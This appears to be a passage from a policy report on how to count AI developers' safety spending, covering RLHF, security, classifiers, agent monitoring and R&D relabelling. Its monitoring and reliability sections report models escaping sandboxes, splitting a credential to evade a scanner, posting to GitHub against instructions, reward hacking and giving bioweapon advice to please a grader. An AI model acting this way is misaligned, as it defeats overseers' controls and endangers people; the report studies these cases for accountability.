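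## Which research counts as safety when it also improves the product?

Anyone who calculates a safety share has to decide whether to count research that also makes models more capable or easier to sell. Such dual-use research is a large part of what developers publish about safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, concerns training models on human feedback, a method that helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Excluding that group would reduce the count of safety papers by almost two-fifths.

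### Narrow, broad and organisational definitions

Narrow definitions cover severe risks from highly capable systems. Delaney and colleagues looked for research on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. Apart from those on human feedback, most of their papers concern interpretability (19), robustness (10) and tests for dangerous capabilities or tendencies (9). They left out fixes to models already in use, methods of protecting models from theft, and the use of AI to strengthen society's defences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of about 69,000 research papers, similarly limits safety to misalignment, misuse and loss of control, because these risks trigger action under companies' own safety frameworks. It classes discrimination and privacy separately, as AI ethics and fairness. Narrow definitions therefore include some misuse, such as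 help with a biological weapon, but probably exclude help with a scam email, although a developer may use the same filter against both.

Broad definitions of AI safety don't require the harm to be severe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing or deploying AI, including bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and economic harm. Their definition leaves out research on who may legitimately hold power over AI and on how AI could help people flourish. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which reviews peer-reviewed work, takes a similarly broad view and treats AI safety as an extension of how engineers make other technologies reliable. The broadest wording comes from a developer, OpenAI, whose *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as "the practice of enabling AI's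 positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a good reason to define the field of AI safety broadly, because its boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts policymakers hear. But a definition that suits a field can work badly for calculating safety's share of a developer's resources. Training a chatbot to make fewer factual errors, for example, reduces misinformation and also improves the product in a way that customers will pay for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also accept that one project can belong to several fields, which is harmless when discussing disciplines but leads to double counting in a budget.

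A broad definition of safety that includes ethics research can more than double the number of papers counted under a narrow one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by whether they matched keywords from safety, from ethics or from both. It found that 2,874 papers (about 45 percent) matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent a mixture. Few of these papers may have come from frontier developers, so the ratio doesn't carry over to any company's budget. For companies, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 papers on "safety & reliability" among 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI, or 20 percent. That category includes reliability work, which safety and ethics researchers both claim, as *Whose Safety?* notes, and which product teams also want.

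An organisational definition avoids these disputes by counting whatever a safety team does. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) partly uses this approach. It draws its safety papers from a list of 35 organisations, including Anthropic, Google Research and Meta, but keeps only the papers related to safety. Inside a company, the equivalent is a list of teams. Anthropic's research page lists teams for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and "frontier red team" work (testing how far a model's capabilities extend). The same page describes Engineering as building the systems that make Claude "reliable and trustworthy", so someone would still have to decide whether Engineering is a safety team. OpenAI's *Research and releases* groups work by topic. Its safety items include detecting misalignment, securing the training environment and updating the Model Spec, which sets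 out how OpenAI's models should behave and is therefore also a product specification.

Team lists are useful mainly because they are easy to check against payroll and compute records, but a company can also easily change them without changing its research. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, a count based on teams would have dropped even if every remaining researcher had continued the same project elsewhere in the company.

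Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) has the most useful developer's taxonomy here because it gives research that serves both safety and the product its own category. "Capabilities" research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment science" examines whether models are really aligned and whether the methods for aligning them work. "Alignment capabilities" research, which falls between the two, develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic says these methods are often but not necessarily economically valuable, since some are inefficient or will become useful only with stronger models. Estimates of safety's share of resources are most open to dispute over how they count this middle category.

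### Three tests for a disputed project

The purpose test counts a project as safety if people started it to reduce risk. This is close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which also depends on the research's aim. The evidence would be documents from before the work started, such as a research proposal that names the risk or minutes of the meeting where the budget was approved. A description written afterwards is much weaker evidence, because by then the company knows which label it prefers.

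Even with good documents, it is not obvious whose purpose counts when a researcher proposes a project to reduce risk but the executive who funds it wants a better chatbot. Purposes also change. A method that starts in an alignment team can move into production within a few years, and if it is still classified by its original purpose, the company can count ordinary product training as safety indefinitely. Research sincerely intended to improve safety may also achieve nothing.

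Under the counterfactual test, a project counts only if the company would not have done it for profit alone. This is the right test for someone who wants to know what a company gives up for safety. Delaney and colleagues offer rough evidence by considering whether work in each research area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. They find three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: safety by design (building systems that are intrinsically safe, for instance with formal proofs), the risks of interactions between AI systems, and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the problem). Work on reducing a model's tendency to seek power may even have a commercial cost, because it can make the model less effective at pursuing long-term goals.

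An auditor can't observe what a company would have done for profit alone, so they would have to infer it from competitors, internal forecasts or cases where the company kept paying for work with no product value. The answer also depends on what counts as profit. If profit includes avoiding scandals and fines, a company has some commercial reason to do almost any visible safety work, so very little would count as safety. The test can also give a lower safety share when the work hasn't changed. If customers begin to demand proof that a model resists hijacking, the company gains a commercial reason for research it was already doing, and its safety share falls even though its models are just as safe.

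The effect test, the most ambitious, counts a project as safety work if it lowers risk more than it raises capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) similarly define AI safety research as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general gains in capability. They worry about developers presenting capability improvements as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing", and they found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They distrust verbal arguments about which research areas are separable, because plausible ones exist on both sides, and want measurements instead.

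Measuring a single project's effect would require training models with and without its result, then comparing the change in risk with the change in capability, which have no common unit. Gan and the AI Futures Project assume a one-fifth ratio for safety work's effect on capability, but even a measured ratio would cover only the capability half of the comparison. The benefits may also arrive years later, with models that do not exist yet. An annual account is harder still because most research fails. An alignment project that uses a million chip-hours and finds nothing has not lowered risk, but leaving it out would understate the resources the company put into trying to reduce it.

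### How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best case for trying the tests, because alignment researchers developed it, companies made money from it, and the people involved have argued about it in public. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text. Such a model contains a great deal of knowledge but hasn't been trained to answer questions, so it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might.

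Developers usually begin by showing the model examples of good answers and training it to imitate them. Then they have the model write two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices they train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. In the standard version, the scores for answers A and B are related to people's choices by

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

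If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from where it started, because otherwise it may learn to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

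The cost is hard to classify because the score is a single number. A rater may prefer an answer because it is more accurate, more polite or less dangerous, and the choice looks the same in the data. In an interview with Lex Fridman, reproduced in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman said in quick succession that the method makes the model "more useful" and that it is how OpenAI aligns the model with what people want.

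### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, explained why in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). He wrote that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people evaluate its actions and train it to favour the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to fail with advanced systems, because people cannot always judge an action's consequences and a model might behave well until it is too late to correct. In the longer term, he was interested in methods that address these problems, such as having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so nobody was going to work on the harder versions until someone had built the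 easy one.

The first project succeeded, and OpenAI published it in 2017. A larger team applied the method to language models and finished its first such project in 2019. After a follow-up paper, the method seemed ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to products. That effort later became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, a record for a consumer application.

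### The dispute over its effect

Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that researchers need basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. He says that building RLHF taught people how to make components work that are also used in many proposals for supervising stronger models, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Anthropic agrees that RLHF was safety research and says its own later work would have been impossible without it. That work includes Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates answers against written principles.

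The main objection is that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed, "wildly" by his own description, that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

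In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that this money would bring advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release would bring advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. He credited its success mostly to a free and convenient chat interface, and to the public's discovery of how good language models had already become.

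The disagreement depends on how well OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter pointed out that their training data might also differ. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023 and which an outsider guessed had been trained without RLHF. The critic thought this showed that a viable product needed RLHF. But the Bing model also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, so poor training data could explain its behaviour.

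Some critics also worried that RLHF hides problems. It trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad to a rater, but some bad behaviour looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseer.

The argument against the work's impact that Christiano finds most compelling is that alignment researchers could have worked on something else until companies developed RLHF for their own reasons, and picked it up then. He had expected the more advanced methods to start working on fairly small language models, but was off by a factor of about 100 in model size. Most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and seems to have started working only later.

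### What the tests say about it

Early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as safety work if the test is its purpose. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full time and well before there was a chatbot to sell, and his stated plan was to move on to harder alignment problems. The production work that grew out of this research has to be judged separately. If a company today collects a million comparisons to make its chatbot's tone more pleasant, the motives of researchers in 2017 are irrelevant to whether that work counts as safety. The test has to be applied to each project and period, and it cannot settle the status of RLHF in general. The term is also ambiguous, since some people use "RLHF" only for training against a reward model, while others include any reinforcement learning on human ratings.

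The counterfactual test gives a similar answer for a different reason. In 2017 most researchers thought RLHF was impractical, so a company interested only in profit would probably have waited. By 2022 the commercial case was strong. Christiano says that someone was always going to do it. One commenter concluded that, if so, the alignment researchers' contribution was "net-neutral". Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that most effects in science and engineering are of this kind. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to the commercial benefit. If his team brought RLHF forward by two years, it deserves credit for two years of earlier alignment work and responsibility for two years of earlier commercial benefit. The more likely it is that others would soon have done the same work, the less credit and responsibility the team has.

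The effect test doesn't produce an answer. Estimates of the harm from ChatGPT range from one to 16 weeks and rest on guesses about how investment affects progress. Nobody in the dispute expressed the safety benefit in weeks or any other unit that could be compared with those estimates. Full access to OpenAI's accounts wouldn't help an auditor, because the disagreement is about what would have happened in the wider world.

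A reasonable treatment would count early research on preference training as safety and routine preference training of a commercial model as a product cost. If the comparisons were chosen partly to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, the training would be a shared cost. The same technique would then change category as it matures, so a company that wants to keep its safety share constant would have to replace the work that no longer counts as safety with new research.

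### Interpretability and reward hacking

Interpretability does better on purpose and on the counterfactual. Anthropic's stated aim is to learn whether a model is only playing along with its safety tests, which behavioural tests may never reveal. Delaney and colleagues expect commercial benefits, including easier hiring, compliance with rules that require explanations, and better model design, but describe the economic ones as indirect. They also note that Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect that company's values and history more than a general business incentive. If the incentive were strong across the industry, Anthropic's competitors would presumably have published more, although they may have kept some work private. The effect is less clear. Anthropic's researchers have located concepts such as deception inside a language model and changed its behaviour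 by strengthening or weakening them, but they acknowledge that this only makes it plausible that interpretability will improve safety. Understanding models better could also help people build more capable ones.

Reward hacking is when a model games its score, for example by editing a test so that it passes instead of fixing the code. Training a model not to do this mostly fails the counterfactual test, because customers want code that works and notice when it doesn't, so developers would probably do the training anyway. The commercial incentive is weaker for cheating that customers can't detect, which is also the more dangerous kind. This work will often have mixed purposes, since an alignment researcher and a product manager can want the same fix.

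A thought experiment in the comments on Christiano's post shows a problem with judging research by its effect. A researcher, Alice, finds that an AI agent has learned to tamper with the source of its reward. She adds a simple search that penalises the agent whenever tampering would be easy from its current position, and the tampering stops. Her colleague Bob objects that a more capable agent could learn a lot about its surroundings through harmless-looking steps and later combine that knowledge to tamper without ever triggering the penalty. Alice has made today's agent more reliable, and so more useful, but may have done little about the risk she cared about. The count should therefore distinguish between removing a hack from a product and studying why hacking arises and whether a fix still works in stronger models. Only one of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected was mainly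 about model organisms, the approach closest to this second kind of work.

### Is embedded safety work impossible to separate?

Developers can make a strong case that this sorting misdescribes how they work. A single training run teaches a model both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones, and no chip in the cluster is used for refusal alone. The engineering for safety and for capabilities is often identical too, so a log of chip use would not distinguish them. In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview, Jan Leike divided the tasks of a future automated alignment researcher into two groups. One group, which includes implementing experiments, running them and examining the results, looks like the traditional engineering that people would do if they only wanted more capable systems.

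Anthropic adds that much safety research needs frontier models, because some methods work only on large models and some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. It also argues that a developer needs the institutional knowledge to put new safety research into real systems quickly. A company that treats safety as a separate budget may end up with a safety team that writes papers while product engineers think safety is someone else's job. A target for that budget would make this worse, because the company could meet it by moving people into the safety team but would get no credit for an engineer who builds a safer product. Delaney and colleagues, who have no product to defend, also say there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

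Much of this is right, but the argument about frontier models would count too much research as safety. If training a stronger model counts as safety work because safety researchers need one to study, then so does nearly all capability research, and the safety share approaches 100 percent at any company with an alignment team. In its own taxonomy, Anthropic keeps capabilities research as a separate category, even though it supplies the models that alignment researchers study. Anthropic also separated safety from other research in 2026, when it reported that about 6 percent of its R&D compute went to safety.

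A developer that cannot fully separate safety work from product work could report three categories: dedicated safety work, work with no safety purpose, and work that serves both, with a description of what the shared category contains. Suppose that of every 100 units of R&D compute, 6 go to dedicated safety projects, 14 to training that serves both purposes, and 80 to everything else. The safety share is then between 6 and 20 percent, depending on how the shared compute is divided. Readers who care about what the company gives up for safety can use the lower figure, and the company can point to the 14 units as evidence that safety is part of its ordinary work.

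A developer could abuse the shared category by putting every project in it. To prevent this, reporting rules could require the developer to name each shared project's safety objective and say what it would do differently without that objective. For preference training, it might stop collecting comparisons about dangerous requests and skip the related tests. If it would change nothing, the project should count as product work.

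## When is reliability, security or monitoring work safety work?

Much of what developers describe as safety work is not research. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic names security, safeguards, alignment and policy as areas where it needs to improve quickly, and only alignment is mainly a research subject. Engineers who secure a computing cluster may reduce risk as much as researchers do, but they also keep a business running, and the purpose and counterfactual tests apply to their work too. Whether a cost is for research or routine operation also matters, because a research project ends and others can reuse its results, while an operating cost lasts as long as the system runs and usually grows with use.

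### Fewer errors and hallucinations

Reliability work makes a model more consistent and reduces hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Customers pay for this, so most of it fails the counterfactual test. The case for counting some of it as safety work is that errors become more dangerous once a model can act. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as simulated. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that preserved their false belief that they were in a simulation. In an ordinary chatbot, the same weakness might only produce a wrong answer.

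"Reliable" can also mean either finishing the task or staying within the instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, so the new model was more dangerous because it was better at finishing tasks.

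OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. There is a good case for counting that training as at least a shared cost, although customers want it too. The same case does not apply to work that only makes a model more persistent.

Anthropic's repair of its training environments included both routine work and research. These environments are automatically scored tasks that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. All of this is maintenance. Fixing a broken task mainly prevents wasted training,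 but fixing one that rewards cheating may also prevent worse behaviour later.

To see what happens without such maintenance, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments where it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons. A count limited to research would include this experiment and leave out the month of repairs. Yet Anthropic considers its investment in reducing reward hacking that spring a major reason its production models are unlikely to behave this way.

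### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so preventing theft also prevents misuse. Anthropic says it must now also guard against its own models hacking their way out of its systems. In 2026 it made its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, which hinders both thieves and misbehaving models.

The case against counting this work is that even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would pay to protect its weights, which are among the most valuable things it owns. Delaney and colleagues left protection against theft out of their definition of safety research. Much of Anthropic's list is also what one would expect of any large software company, such as retiring old infrastructure and making internal services verify each other's identity. Another item is reducing the number of accounts with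 standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This protects both, and there is no obvious way to divide the cost between them.

One could count only the security work that goes beyond what commercial interest would justify. There is some evidence that Anthropic's security effort, which began in early April, went that far, because it took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and product teams stopped developing most new features. But a serious breach could easily harm Anthropic's business more than delaying a few features would, so commercial interest may have justified even this effort.

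Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy" as part of a security effort. It disclosed the move on 31 August, but most of the effort came before the July incidents. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic "is seconding" the 150 engineers to focus primarily on security. The present tense makes an old transfer sound new, and the description leaves out reliability and privacy.

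A safety headcount depends heavily on these details. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, so adding all 150 engineers would more than double the total. But if each engineer stayed for three months, they would add only about 38 people to the average for the year. If a third of their work was security, and reliability and privacy don't count, the addition falls to about 13. Anthropic has not published how the work was divided or how long each assignment lasted, so readers cannot choose between these figures.

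Nearly all this work is routine operations. An exception is Anthropic's use of unreleased models to attack the software that isolates them. These attacks find weaknesses to repair, but they may also teach researchers something about what the models can do.

Security measures can cause delays that do not show up as spending. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that stricter security in its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold in mid-August. A safety share based on spending can include the hours that engineers spent building better sandboxes but not the delay to other research, so it will understate what such a company gave up.

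### Safeguards on customer traffic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. They are trained on data generated from a set of written rules, or "constitution". They are a strong candidate for safety work because their purpose is to prevent severe misuse, and customers gain little from having their own questions screened. But a company may be unable to sell a powerful model without them, because of legal risk or its own safety rules. In that case they are part of the cost of serving customers, like fraud checks at a bank.

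Developing a classifier is research, and running it on every conversation is operations. Published figures show how much successful research can change the operating cost. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, used a sample of real customer queries to estimate that the first system added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. The system also raised the share of conversations the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* that the extra compute made its models more expensive to use.

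*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced the computing power its classifiers need. Attackers had learned to make a model disguise its answers, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the researchers built an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question. It used about 50 percent more computing power than the earlier system. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic first and passes about a tenth of it to a model that needs roughly three times as much computing power. Together with other engineering improvements, this reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

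The last step was to use linear probes, simple formulas that detect signs of harmful content in the main model's internal activity. The main model produces that activity anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. In the final system, a probe screens all the traffic, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, examines only the cases flagged as suspicious. This system uses less than a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier.

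| System | Published cost | Chip-hours per 100 spent running the main model |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers | 23.7% of the model's running cost | 24 |
| Exchange classifier | About 50% more than the first classifiers | about 36 |
| Two stages | 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier | about 7 |
| Two stages with probes | More than 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier | under 1 |

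The last column treats cost as proportional to chip-hours. Its lower three figures are rough because they apply the 23.7 percent to later systems that guarded different models. A classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage when it guards a larger model.

Suppose a developer uses half its compute to serve customers and screens all their conversations. The first classifiers would take almost 10 percent of its total compute, and the newest system less than half a percent. If the developer counts this compute as safety, its safety share falls by about nine percentage points when it switches to the newest system, although the protection improves. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single attack method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions from the newest system. It also flags only 0.05 percent of traffic. A rule that rewards using more compute on safeguards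 would give the developer a reason to keep the older system.

Overhead figures also don't show which conversations a safeguard covers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run the classifiers on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A developer could truthfully report the cost of its classifiers over such a period without disclosing the gap.

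### Monitoring of internal agents

Monitoring a developer's own agents is closer to the central concern of alignment research, because it aims to detect models acting against their overseers' wishes. In one case OpenAI describes, a security scanner blocked its long-running model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner would not detect the full credential. The model's reasoning included the explicit aim of getting around the scanner. Each step could look harmless on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

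The counterargument is that any company that gives agents access to its systems has to supervise them. In another session, the same model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before taking effect. An ordinary IT department would also want to catch that. Monitoring also allows the developer to use more agents. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after the incidents and restored limited access once the new safeguards were in place. If the agents work on making models more capable, supervising them is partly a cost of capability research.

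OpenAI says its larger monitoring system, which includes token-by-token detectors and automated investigators, has an overhead of roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", not of the whole training run. In reinforcement learning, only the model's attempts at its tasks count as inference; updating its weights does not. If attempts use 60 of every 100 chip-hours, monitoring adds about 12 chip-hours rather than 20. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of training or evaluation.

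The system's total cost also depends on how much work OpenAI requires it to cover. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the model Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. The amount of work to monitor is also growing quickly. According to OpenAI, agents in its research organisation overtook people in total hours worked only in the summer of 2026.

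Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow range of content, while OpenAI's investigators have to work out what an agent is trying to do over a long series of actions. OpenAI's overhead of 20 percent, compared with the perhaps 1 percent that Anthropic's classifiers now add, therefore doesn't show that OpenAI takes monitoring more seriously. Anthropic's experience suggests that OpenAI's overhead could fall a good deal as the methods improve.

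Developers would report safeguards and monitoring most clearly if they separated research from running costs and stated how much activity the running costs cover. Readers could then tell whether a developer that spends more on monitoring is watching each agent more closely or just running more agents.

### How common is relabelling when a category pays?

Because so many cases are borderline, a developer could raise its reported safety share by relabelling existing work as safety work without changing the work itself. Outsiders cannot inspect developers' accounts, so the best available evidence on relabelling comes from tax breaks for research and development, where companies also gain by placing ordinary costs in a favoured category.

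In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a programme that cut a company's tax rate to 15 percent if its R&D spending reached a set share of its sales. From 2008 the standard rate was 25 percent, and the threshold was 6 percent of sales for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. Companies also had to apply, pass a special audit and meet other conditions. The researchers had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

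Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies already had low tax rates before 2008 and showed no clear clustering then. After the government abolished those rates, they began to cluster at 3 percent. The tax cut evidently changed what companies reported, but the clustering alone does not show whether they did more research.

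To test whether companies were relabeling other costs as R&D, Chen and colleagues looked at the rest of their administrative expenses. Chinese accounting rules place R&D in that category, along with items such as office equipment and managers' travel. If a company relabels some of these items as R&D, its other reported administrative expenses should fall. They fell abruptly at each threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D spending they needed to qualify.

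Chen and colleagues then built a model in which each company can reach the threshold by doing more research, relabelling, or both, and fitted it to the data for large companies. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. But in the model, the median company that responded to the programme also increased its actual R&D by 16.4 percent.

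Some of the fall in other expenses could be legitimate. A company may actually have moved money from administration to research, or started to record research costs that it used to overlook. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and their other main estimates barely changed. That doesn't establish how much of the drop was real, so the 24.2 percent estimate still depends on treating it as mostly relabelling.

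Two of their other findings bear on proposals for a minimum safety share, which would create a similar threshold. First, relabelling a small amount cost companies little, but the cost rose steeply with the amount. A developer at 23 percent would therefore be more tempted to relabel to meet a 25 percent requirement than one at 5 percent. Second, companies did not appear to manipulate their sales figures, which the tax authority could compare with invoices from their business partners. They seem to have shifted costs between internal categories, which were harder to check. A frontier developer that rents its chips is in a similar position, because its cloud provider has a record of the developer's total use but not necessarily of what each chip was used for.

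The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), regularly publishes estimates of incorrect claims for research tax relief. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* puts error and fraud at 6.4 percent of the relief in 2023–24, or £493 million, with a range from 3.8 to 11.1 percent. The rate was 11.1 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.2 percent in the other main scheme, which covered large companies and some smaller ones. HMRC also gives an illustrative figure of 5.3 percent for each of the next two years, as it does not yet have enough results from its checks. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* explains that the UK's public auditor qualified its opinion on part of HMRC's accounts because of the amount of error and fraud in research relief and Child Benefit.

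The estimated rate fell from 17.6 percent for 2021–22 to 9.9 percent for 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), which attributes the fall to tighter rules and more checking. The further fall to 6.4 percent is less certain because HMRC changed its method for large companies and found no statistically significant change in the rate for the small-company scheme.

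These percentages include everything from honest mistakes to deliberate non-compliance, not just relabelling, although one common error is to claim for spending that was not part of qualifying research. HMRC found that about half of claims from 2020–21 contained some non-compliance, but fewer than a tenth showed signs of fraud, according to haskelecon's blog post *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026). If the same holds for safety accounts, many errors would come from people who believe that their project qualifies.

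The Chinese and British figures show that rewarding a category can lead companies to put the wrong costs in it. They are not evidence that any AI developer has done so, and applying 24.2 or 6.4 percent to a developer's safety figure as a correction would be wrong because the incentives differ. A company that qualified in China received a large tax cut and risked punishment if an audit exposed misreporting. A frontier developer that overstates its safety work today gains mainly in reputation, but it is also less likely to be caught because no outside auditor checks the figure.

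Chen and colleagues' method suggests checking whether some other activity shrank, which should happen if resources were really transferred but not if existing work was relabelled. By that standard, Anthropic's account of its 150 engineers describes a real transfer, because the company says it stopped developing most new product features at the same time.

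## How far does the figure move when the counting rules change?

An invented example shows how much a safety share depends on the counting rules. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in a year, measured in chip-hours. Serving customers takes 30 units, including 2 for safeguards. Capability research and training take 60, including 12 for post-training that makes the model both more useful and safer. Post-training is the stage after pretraining and includes training on human feedback. Alignment and interpretability research takes 3 units, and risk evaluations take 2. The remaining 5 go to running AI agents inside the company, including 1 for monitoring them.

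The table adds one kind of work at a time. The last column leaves out everything that serves customers.

| Work counted as safety | Units so far | Share of all 100 units | Share of the 70 non-customer units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 3 | 3% | 4.3% |
| Plus risk evaluations | 5 | 5% | 7.1% |
| Plus safeguards and monitoring | 8 | 8% | 8.6% |
| Plus half the shared post-training | 14 | 14% | 17.1% |
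| Plus the other half | 20 | 20% | 25.7% |

The company could truthfully report anything from 3 to 25.7 percent for the same year's work. The last column also drops the 2 units of customer safeguards from the numerator. Leaving them in would give 20 out of 70, or 28.6 percent, which mixes two definitions.

In a single year, changing the denominator moves the figure less than changing the numerator, but the denominator can distort a trend. If customer traffic doubles to 60 units and research compute stays the same, total compute rises to 130 units and the share for alignment and interpretability falls from 3 to 2.3 percent. OpenAI's total compute also grew after its 2023 pledge. Alignment and interpretability's share of non-customer compute would stay at 4.3 percent, so that denominator is better for tracking how a company divides its research. Total compute is better for judging safety work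 against the size of the whole business.

### Dividing one training run

The largest jump in the table comes from the 12 units of shared post-training. Counting half of them as safety work is a guess. Cost accounting offers better rules, but they require extra information. Suppose that training the model only for usefulness would have taken 10 units (C(useful)), and training it only for safety would have taken 5 (C(safe)). Training for both together took 12 (C(both)), saving 3 units because much of the work overlaps.

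The incremental cost of safety is what it adds to a run that the company would do anyway:

C(both) − C(useful) = 12 − 10 = 2.

The stand-alone cost is what safety would cost by itself, C(safe) = 5. Neither the stand-alone cost nor the incremental cost can be used for both safety and product work at once. The incremental costs are 2 and 7, which leaves 3 of the company's 12 units unassigned. The stand-alone costs add up to 15, so if a safety team and a product team each reported theirs, the company would count 3 units twice.

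Proportional division assigns the whole cost according to some weight w:

C(both) × w(safe) / [w(safe) + w(useful)].

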